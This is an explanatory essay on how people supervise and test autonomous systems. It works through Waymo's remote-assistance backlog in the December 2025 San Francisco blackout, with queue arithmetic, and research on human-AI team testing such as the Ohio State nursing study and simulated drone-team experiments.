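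Better machines let one operator supervise more of them. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that remote interventions per delivery in one Seoul fleet fell to about an eighth of their original level in two years. One operator there now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three. The fan-out formula predicts most of this gain. If an operator with three robots can leave each one alone eight times as long, the fan-out rises from 1 + 2 = 3 to 1 + 16 = 17.

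### When one event affects every machine

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. These workers only answer requests, so the ratio may be less alarming than laboratory results make it seem. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an experiment in which people controlling 16 simulated missiles did significantly worse than people controlling 8 or 12, but they had to keep track of every missile.

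Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can handle 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every half hour, an average of 100 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants are busy 71% of the time. If the cars ask independently of one another, more than 140 requests will arrive in only about one minute in 15,000, or once every ten days, and the backlog will soon clear.

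If a blackout doubles the requests to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,200 after 20 minutes. At 140 requests cleared a minute, the last car in the queue will wait nearly 9 minutes. Yet the average for the whole day rises only from 100 requests a minute to about 101, so a manager who planned staffing from daily averages would see almost nothing wrong.

The queue also outlasts the event. If requests fall back to 100 a minute, the assistants have capacity for only 40 extra, and need another 30 minutes to catch up. Small changes make a large difference:

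| What changes | Requests cleared per minute | Queue after 20 minutes | Wait for the last request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 140 | 1,200 | 8.6 minutes |
| 20 more assistants from the start | 180 | 400 | 2.2 minutes |
| 20 more assistants after 10 minutes | 140, then 180 | 800 | 4.4 minutes |
| Confusing scenes take 40 seconds each | 105 | 1,900 | 18 minutes |
| Cars send 40% fewer requests | 140 | Hardly any | Seconds |

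This illustration is not a model of Waymo. The company has not published its request rate or exact handling time, and its 70 workers serve several cities. In a real queue, a waiting car can't send a second request, which slows the queue's growth, but it may block other cars that then need help themselves.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars stopped in already congested streets.

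The timing comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) filed one, and the city filed the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark, and the cars cope |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Power failures at Waymo's own facilities lead it to start recalling some cars |
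| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests climb well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped robotaxi then blocks |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo about the ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | They call again. At about the same time, Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another robotaxi blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and a third was in the way at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The hotline had become a second queue, which delayed the dispatchers even though they knew which cars mattered most.

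According to Waymo's filing, only 829 of its vehicles were in the area affected by the blackout at some point between noon and 11 p.m., so the number that stopped can't be over 1,500, as SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported. The filing counts 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes, so some cars stopped more than once. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest, at least 63 cases by SFCTA's count.

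Even 1,593 is an imperfect measure of the backlog. Waymo says the count includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. But it counts a two-minute stoppage and an hour-long one equally, and Waymo has not disclosed how long the stoppages lasted. City staff logged 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but they were too busy to record every problem.

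### Asking less often

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and that they worked in smaller outages. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars can rely more on their own reading of a dark signal. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager saying that the cars then "don't even need to reach out" to remote assistance.

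As the queue table suggests, this is probably the most effective change, because it works immediately and needs no extra staff. But it removes a safety check from hundreds of cars at once. Suppose a car on its own makes a dangerous choice at one dark signal in 1,000, and a remote check would catch nine in ten of those choices. In 7,000 crossings, the cars would make an average of seven dangerous choices without checks, and fewer than one if they asked every time.

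A dark signal isn't always a four-way stop, either, because police may be directing traffic by hand, as they did at some of San Francisco's intersections that evening. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 partly because its cars had trouble at intersections that people were controlling by hand. The report doesn't connect that problem to the blackout update, but the problem suggests that a car should still request help if it detects someone in the road waving at traffic, even in a region marked as blacked out.

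### Stopping earlier

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Suspension takes effect slowly, which supports this view. Complaints peaked after Waymo had stopped offering rides, because the cars were still on the streets and had to get through the same dark intersections to leave.

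Suspending service too early also has drawbacks. Some people needed rides that evening because their trains had stopped. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager told the city's supervisors that the company had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. Waymo had also relied on the power company's estimates of when power would return, which were too optimistic.

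Waymo could have refused new trips into the dark area while finishing those under way. It made a partial withdrawal of this kind in November 2026, when it stopped using freeways nationwide but kept running on other roads. California had already banned its cars from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock.

### Answering the right car first

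When a queue is unavoidable, answering the most important requests first can reduce the harm it does without making it shorter. Nehme and Cummings contrast this approach with first come, first served. Suppose 30 of the 200 requests a minute come from cars that are blocking something important. If assistants always answer these first, those cars wait only a few seconds. The other cars share the remaining 110 answers a minute, and the last of them waits about 11 minutes instead of 9.

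Waymo told the supervisors that it was creating a triage system, but urgent requests are hard to identify. A car may not detect an ambulance two blocks back, and in December the dispatchers who knew about one were on hold. A ranking program may place an unfamiliar danger near the bottom because nobody gave it a priority. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) warns that missing a high-priority task in a time-critical system can be catastrophic. Dispatchers therefore need a way to move a car to the front of the queue themselves.

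Some cars also can't move until others do. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith points out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis and suggests treating the fleet as one system instead of a set of independent cars. If car A is stuck behind B, and B behind C, an assistant may free all three by answering C first, while answering A first achieves nothing.

A central program could find such chains and route other cars away from them. But it could also send the same wrong instruction to the whole fleet, and it would be useless if the disaster cut communications. Each car therefore needs a safe way to get off the road by itself.

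### Keeping people in reserve

One way to prevent queues is to employ more assistants. A California Legislature analysis says an early version of SB 1246 required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. Under that rule, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty. At the rates assumed above, they would be busy 5% of the time on an ordinary day and 10% in the blackout, so there would be no queue. But they would also be bored and out of practice, which Bainbridge warned makes people worse at handling the rare events they are there for.

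An on-call reserve is cheaper, but the queue table shows the problems a ten-minute delay causes. Reserve members also need regular practice to stay quick and accurate. Remote workers can't physically move a stalled car. One idea at the hearing was for Waymo to pay people from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help with stalled cars in person, though they might get caught in the same traffic.

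One advantage of having staff in distant cities is that a local blackout doesn't affect them. Waymo's remote workers are in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. San Francisco Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned whether the city should rely on workers in the Philippines during an emergency, but if all the remote workers had been in San Francisco, some might have lost power too.

Regulators have so far taken different approaches. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new state rules will require licences and emergency response plans. In California, San Francisco asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft from September, has sections on permits, airports and vehicle design but none on emergency plans or the number of assistants.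 But the legislature sent SB 1246 to the governor, and *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes the bill as giving first responders "a direct line to someone who can act".

### Acting before saturation

Each of these remedies takes time to work, so a company has to start before it is overwhelmed. This is the main practical lesson of Woods's theory of graceful extensibility. Every system has a limit, so Woods advises teams to monitor their spare capacity and to add more, shed work or get help from neighbours before it runs out. Once a team is saturated, it has nobody free to organise the response.

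Suppose the 70 assistants start with 100 requests a minute, and the number rises by 5 every minute. Reserve staff need 10 minutes to log on. The manager could call them when the team gets close to its limit or when cars start to wait:

| When the manager calls the reserve | Call | Arrival | Queue on arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests reach 80% of capacity | Minute 2 | Minute 12 | About 50 |
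| New requests face a 2-minute wait | Minute 19 | Minute 29 | About 1,060 |

Under the early rule, the manager would often call people in unnecessarily, because on a normal day requests would reach 80% of capacity by chance in about one minute out of eight. Averaging requests over ten minutes would prevent nearly all these false alarms. It would also delay the call by four or five minutes, but the queue would still be only about 200 when the reserve arrived.

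Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden increase in requests about dead traffic signals, which should help in the next blackout. After an earthquake, though, most requests might be about rubble, crowds or damaged roads, and the alert might not go off even as the queue grew. Measuring how busy the assistants are would detect a surge from any cause, including an unforeseen one.

The same event can also overload the neighbours who are asked to help. Firefighters and other city workers ended up moving some of Waymo's stopped cars on a day when the fire department received 58% more calls than average and the emergency line about 40% more. A useful plan would identify helpers whom the same disaster is unlikely to overload and include a prior agreement with them on when to call.

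### One ship before a fleet

Designers of unmanned ships have been more cautious about how many ships one team handles. *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy* (Veitch, Kaland and Alsos, 2021) describes a shore control centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. If a ship's software can't solve a navigation problem, the ship goes into a fail-safe state until someone on shore deals with the problem and hands control back. This is much like a robotaxi waiting for advice, but the shore operator can have a far larger role in running the ship.

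The centre starts with one operator and one vessel. The operator plans the voyage, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and reviews it afterwards. The plan moves on to several vessels only when the risk of running one is acceptable. Veitch and colleagues treat running several as a different job that adds the tasks of managing the fleet and dividing work among operators. The fan-out formula does not capture this difference, because it treats each additional machine as more of the same work.

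Starting with one ship leaves the centre with plenty of spare capacity but gives up most of the savings that make remote operation attractive. It also doesn't prove that a larger fleet will be safe. Ten ships that each run well on their own could all need help at once when a storm arrives or satellite navigation fails, and a ship that stops in a busy channel may drift into danger while it waits. Before adding ships, the centre would have to test how it handles simultaneous requests from the whole fleet.

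The design is based on workshops and visits to similar workplaces. At one of these, a remote air traffic control centre, operators turned on the sound of aircraft engines to get a better feel for the airfield. The full-scale centre was still being built in 2021, and Veitch and colleagues found only a handful of others, none with a proven way of operating. Robotaxi companies have far more experience of running many vehicles at once, including when it goes wrong.

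## Testing how people and machines cope with surprises together

Waymo's confirmation checks worked in smaller power cuts but overwhelmed its remote assistants during a larger one in San Francisco, so success in mild cases is weak evidence about severe ones. Testing a machine alone also gives little evidence of how well people will perform with it. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, reports that AI performance during development doesn't reliably predict performance in use, citing sepsis-prediction programs that did much worse in real hospitals.

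Testing people and machines as teams is fairly new. When IDA, a US non-profit that advises the Department of Defense, wrote its guidance *Characterizing Human Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021), the human-machine teams the department was developing had never been formally tested.

### What an average hides

As with the persuasive explanations described earlier, an average can hide the harm that wrong advice does, even in a test of people and machine together. Suppose nurses judge 1,000 patients, once alone and once with an AI aid:

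| The aid's advice | Patients | Correct without aid | Correct with aid | Mistakes without aid | Mistakes with aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 900 | 80% | 92% | 180 | 72 |
| Slightly off | 80 | 70% | 70% | 24 | 24 |
| Badly wrong | 20 | 90% | 30% | 2 | 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 79% | 89% | 206 | 110 |

The aid nearly halves the total number of mistakes. But among the last 20 patients, whom nurses find easy without the aid, it raises the number of mistakes from 2 to 14.

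The aid might still be worth having. It prevents 108 ordinary mistakes and causes 12 of the other kind, so it does more good than harm unless the mistakes it causes are more than nine times as bad as the ones it prevents. A hospital that knows only the two averages can't make this comparison. It may not even find the problem, because a random sample of 50 patients has a 36% chance of including none of the last group.

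### Joint activity testing

Researchers at Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab began developing a method for finding such cases in 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, explain that it measures how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. In outline, a test works like this:

1. Collect cases with known outcomes, ranging from easy to very hard.
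2. Run the machine on each case, and make sure the set includes some where it is right, some where it is mediocre and some where it is badly wrong.
3. Have people work through the cases with the machine and without it.
4. Plot their performance against difficulty, with one line for each version.
5. Look for places where the lines cross or drop steeply.

For the patients above, the line for nurses with the aid would start higher than the other line, meet it in the middle and end far below it.

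The shape of a line can matter more than its average height. Here are two invented aids, tested at four levels of difficulty:

| Correct decisions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With aid A | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 82.5% |
| With aid B | 95% | 94% | 90% | 60% | 84.8% |

Performance was better on average with aid B, but it fell by 30 points at the last step, which is the brittleness Woods describes. A buyer who expects cases harder than level 4 should probably choose aid A.

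Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page offering the method to industry, promises predictions beyond the tested conditions. Some caution is needed because performance with A could also collapse at level 5. The graph can show a collapse that has begun, but it can't rule out a later one.

Testers also have to decide what "difficulty" means. A case that is hard for the machine may be easy for a nurse, so it helps to sort cases both by how wrong the machine is and by how hard people find them without its help.

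### Nurses and the red bar

The lab's largest published test appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive care cases. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants saw each patient's details, vital signs and lab results, then rated their concern from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

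Participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

Morey, Rayo and Woods report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

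A loss can exceed 100% because the figures measure changes in how well people distinguished emergency patients from the rest. As a rough example, suppose a nurse without AI rates their concern 3 points higher for emergency patients than for others. A 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% loss would close it. With a 120% loss, the nurse would be 0.6 points more worried about the patients who were fine than about the emergency patients.

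Adding explanatory annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so leaving out the prediction would reduce both the benefit and the harm.

Where the algorithm was weak, nurses using it failed to correct it and misjudged patients they would have assessed easily alone. Separate tests would have suggested that the nurses and the algorithm would work well together, because each did well on cases that were hard for the other. Further analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, so the researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness or a deliberate decision to rely on the AI. If that is right, telling people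 to guard against automation bias would probably not help much.

An average could easily have hidden the harm. If every case were at one extreme or the other, with a typical gain of 60% or loss of 108%, the AI would improve the average as long as it misled people in fewer than about 36% of cases. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) gives the study's two minimum requirements for testing, which are to evaluate people and AI together and to do so with AI performance ranging from strong to weak.

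The study had an impressive number of participants but only ten cases, so the figures for the extremes must come from few patients. Twelve licensed nurses are also too few to show how experienced staff would perform, although the analysis adjusted for clinical experience. Unlike the participants, a nurse on a ward could also go and look at the patient.

Rayo's lab is also working on design principles. The first is that a machine should show how its model of a situation differs from reality, even when it can't detect the difference itself. A dashboard could partly do this by listing the readings behind its prediction. A nurse might then notice that the prediction didn't account for a slow rise in heart rate.

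### A pilot that fails on cue

The nurses only had to judge a patient's condition, but an operator often also has to get a malfunctioning system working again. Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir and colleagues study this with teams that fly a simulated reconnaissance drone. A navigator plans the route, a photographer takes pictures of targets, and both communicate with the pilot by text.

The researchers told participants that the pilot was an autonomous agent. It was actually a trained experimenter in another room, who used a script and a restricted vocabulary and could simulate failures at chosen moments.

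Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, analysed 22 teams. Each flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, a week or two apart. The first mission had no failures, and each later one included an automation failure and an autonomy failure. The last also had a cyber-attack. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, describes what went wrong and how teams could fix it:

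| Type of failure | What happened | What the team had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation | The pilot's or photographer's screen lost information, such as speed and altitude | Send the missing information to that teammate |
| Autonomy | The pilot misunderstood all or part of the information about a target, or flew on before the photo | Keep repeating the information, or tell the pilot to go back |
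| Cyber-attack | The pilot flew the drone to enemy territory | Contact an intelligence officer |

Teams had about 400 seconds to overcome a failure and take a good photo. Their recovery score was the share of failures they resolved.

A score like this doesn't show how a team spent its time. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues therefore measured two parts of a recovery: how long a team took to design a new way of working and how long it took to put it into practice. They expressed each as a share of the 2,400-second mission.

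Suppose two teams both recover in 240 seconds, or 10% of the mission. One spends 200 seconds working out what to do and 40 doing it, while the other spends 40 seconds working it out and 200 doing it. The first team probably needs a better display, and the second needs better controls.

Measurement should also continue after the repair. Woods wants tests to check whether teams can resume work despite lingering effects. A team might correct the pilot and then miss the next three targets because it is running late. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method that tracks the human and machine parts of a system before, during and after a disturbance. Its committee considers such work promising but wants more research to validate it.

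### What the better teams did

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) reports that teams handled automation failures better than autonomy failures. As the missions went on, they overcame more automation failures but fewer autonomy failures.

Demir and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: automation failures were more obvious, the pilot's odd behaviour took longer to identify, and people may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, cast some doubt on the third reason. They found that trust in the pilot fell over time in all groups and was lowest in the teams that performed worst. Too much trust probably wasn't the main problem, although trust can fall and still be too high.

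How teams communicated seems to have mattered more. Demir and colleagues recorded who sent a message in each minute and looked for repeating patterns. Teams with steadier patterns recovered from more autonomy failures, perhaps because they kept repeating their instructions until the pilot responded. But teams with very steady patterns recovered from fewer automation failures, which required teammates to exchange information they didn't normally share.

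These patterns accounted for 28% of the variation in recovery from autonomy failures, compared with 12% for trust. Both figures are uncertain because the analysis averaged communication over whole sessions and treated teammates as independent cases.

Lematta counted new kinds of messages, meaning those with content, a sender or a recipient that the team had not used before, apart from routine messages about targets. Nineteen teams fell into three groups by performance:

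| Average per mission | Best 5 teams | Middle 7 teams | Weakest 7 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures overcome | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| New kinds of messages | 46 | 22 | 36 |

The best teams tried more new messages than the middle teams, but the weakest teams apparently did too. Experimenting may help only when the messages' content and timing are right. Only the difference between the best and middle teams was statistically significant, and Lematta used a lenient threshold because the sample was small.

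A training experiment with 30 teams gives better evidence about causes. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) gave some teams a practice mission in which the pilot sent and requested information earlier than usual. These teams later shared more information without being asked, photographed targets faster and overcame more autonomy failures. Other teams practised with a pilot whose behaviour lowered their expectations. Their trust held up better over time, but they performed no better than teams with ordinary training.

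Johnson and colleagues had expected the communication practice to help with automation failures, so the benefit for autonomy failures needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Still, the experiment suggests that teammates can learn useful habits from a machine that communicates well.

### Before there is a system to test

Changing a system is expensive once it is working. Designers can look for problems earlier, starting by consulting experts who have handled similar work.

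A good interview focuses on one difficult incident. The interviewer builds a timeline, asks what the expert noticed and considered at each decision, and then asks what would have happened if some detail had been different. The Hamburg diversion scenario, which showed that the aid did not consider traffic, came from a single pilot's account. However, experts can describe only the systems they have used, and they may misremember what they knew at the time.

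Designers can then examine how a planned machine would fit into the work. The list of messages that Larwood and colleagues use is part of a larger analysis, which has five steps:

1. Draw the person's work and the machine's work as two parallel loops, each of which observes, interprets, decides and acts.
2. Mark every point where something passes from one loop to the other.
3. Ask general questions at each point. Would a tiny change in the input produce a very different output? Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the design conditions? Will the person use the output as the designer intended?
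4. Turn each possible failure into a specific one for this system.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

Their air traffic control example draws on an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. If a program revises its suggested landing order every 5 seconds but the controller needs 20 seconds to check a suggestion, the advice could change four times during one check. Each loop might work well alone, so the mismatch appears only when the designer draws them side by side. The program should ignore small changes, which is also the fix for the light that kept flipping between green and red.

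Larwood and colleagues don't test whether their method predicts problems in a real system. McCafferty and Bumgardner apply a related method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to a test programme for a remotely piloted aircraft and compare it with the traditional way of analysing test hazards. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it covers interactions as well as broken parts.

Simulating the work can show whether an operator would have time for it. Suppose a controller has 45 seconds of work in each minute of heavy traffic, and checking a new program's advice adds 20 seconds. The controller falls behind by 5 seconds a minute and is a full minute late after 12 minutes. Howard (2007), in *A Systematic Approach to Predict Performance of Human–Automation Systems*, also included the effect of workload on how well a person performs, though only for repetitive tasks. A simulated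 controller does only what its programmer specified, whereas a real one might keep up by skipping the checks and then miss bad advice.

Designers can also have a person play the machine, as in the drone experiments, but participants' beliefs about the machine affect the results. In an earlier experiment with 20 drone teams, a participant was the pilot in every team, but the researchers told half of the teams that their pilot was synthetic. Those teams planned less and photographed targets less efficiently than the others.

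All of these methods take skilled work. *EDGE*, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, aims to make designing and testing interfaces for unusual situations fast and repeatable enough to become part of ordinary development.

### One-time surprises, low stakes and small samples

An event fully surprises a participant only once. In the drone experiment, teams had encountered all six automation and autonomy failures by the end of mission 4. They sent an average of 38 new kinds of messages per mission in missions 2 to 4 and 29 in missions 5 to 9. The number rose to 45 in mission 10, which introduced the cyber-attack but also had a heavier workload.

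Researchers can respond by analysing first encounters separately, or by giving each person one serious surprise after a long run of ordinary cases. Collecting 30 first encounters with each of four displays would take 120 participants. Mixing the machine's errors in with its good advice, as in the nursing study, needs fewer participants. They may learn to expect errors, but they still don't know which advice is wrong, and real operators are in much the same position.

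Simulators also lack real danger. Researchers can't endanger a real aircraft to see how its crew responds, so studies of real flights tend to lack surprises. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, studied trust during normal operations of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. A simulator can show which of two displays would be better in a real emergency only if fear affects people's use of both equally, and fear might make a crowded display much harder to use than a simple one. A simulator result is more convincing when investigations of real accidents support it.

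Small samples of experts are the third difficulty. Most of the Ohio State lab's projects have had 20 to 30 participants, and the realistic nuclear test of ecological displays had six crews. If each operator meets a problem once, the chance that nobody in the test has trouble with it is:

| Operators tested | Problem affects 1 operator in 5 | Problem affects 1 operator in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |
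| 25 | 0.4% | 28% |
| 462 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

A small test can show that a design has a flaw but can't show that it has none. One solution is to test hundreds of students to find the general pattern, then check it with a few experts. Morey, Rayo and Woods support this approach, noting that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But students can't stand in for experts at work that takes years to learn, such as flying an airliner with several failed systems.

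Finally, test designers can only include surprises they have thought of. Joint activity testing partly avoids this limit by varying how wrong the machine is, regardless of why it is wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods also warn against just patching each failure that a test reveals, since no test can cover everything. They want tests to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

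The cause of an error can still matter. Participants in the nursing study could check a wrong prediction against the patient's data, but if a faulty sensor had caused the error, those data could have been wrong too.
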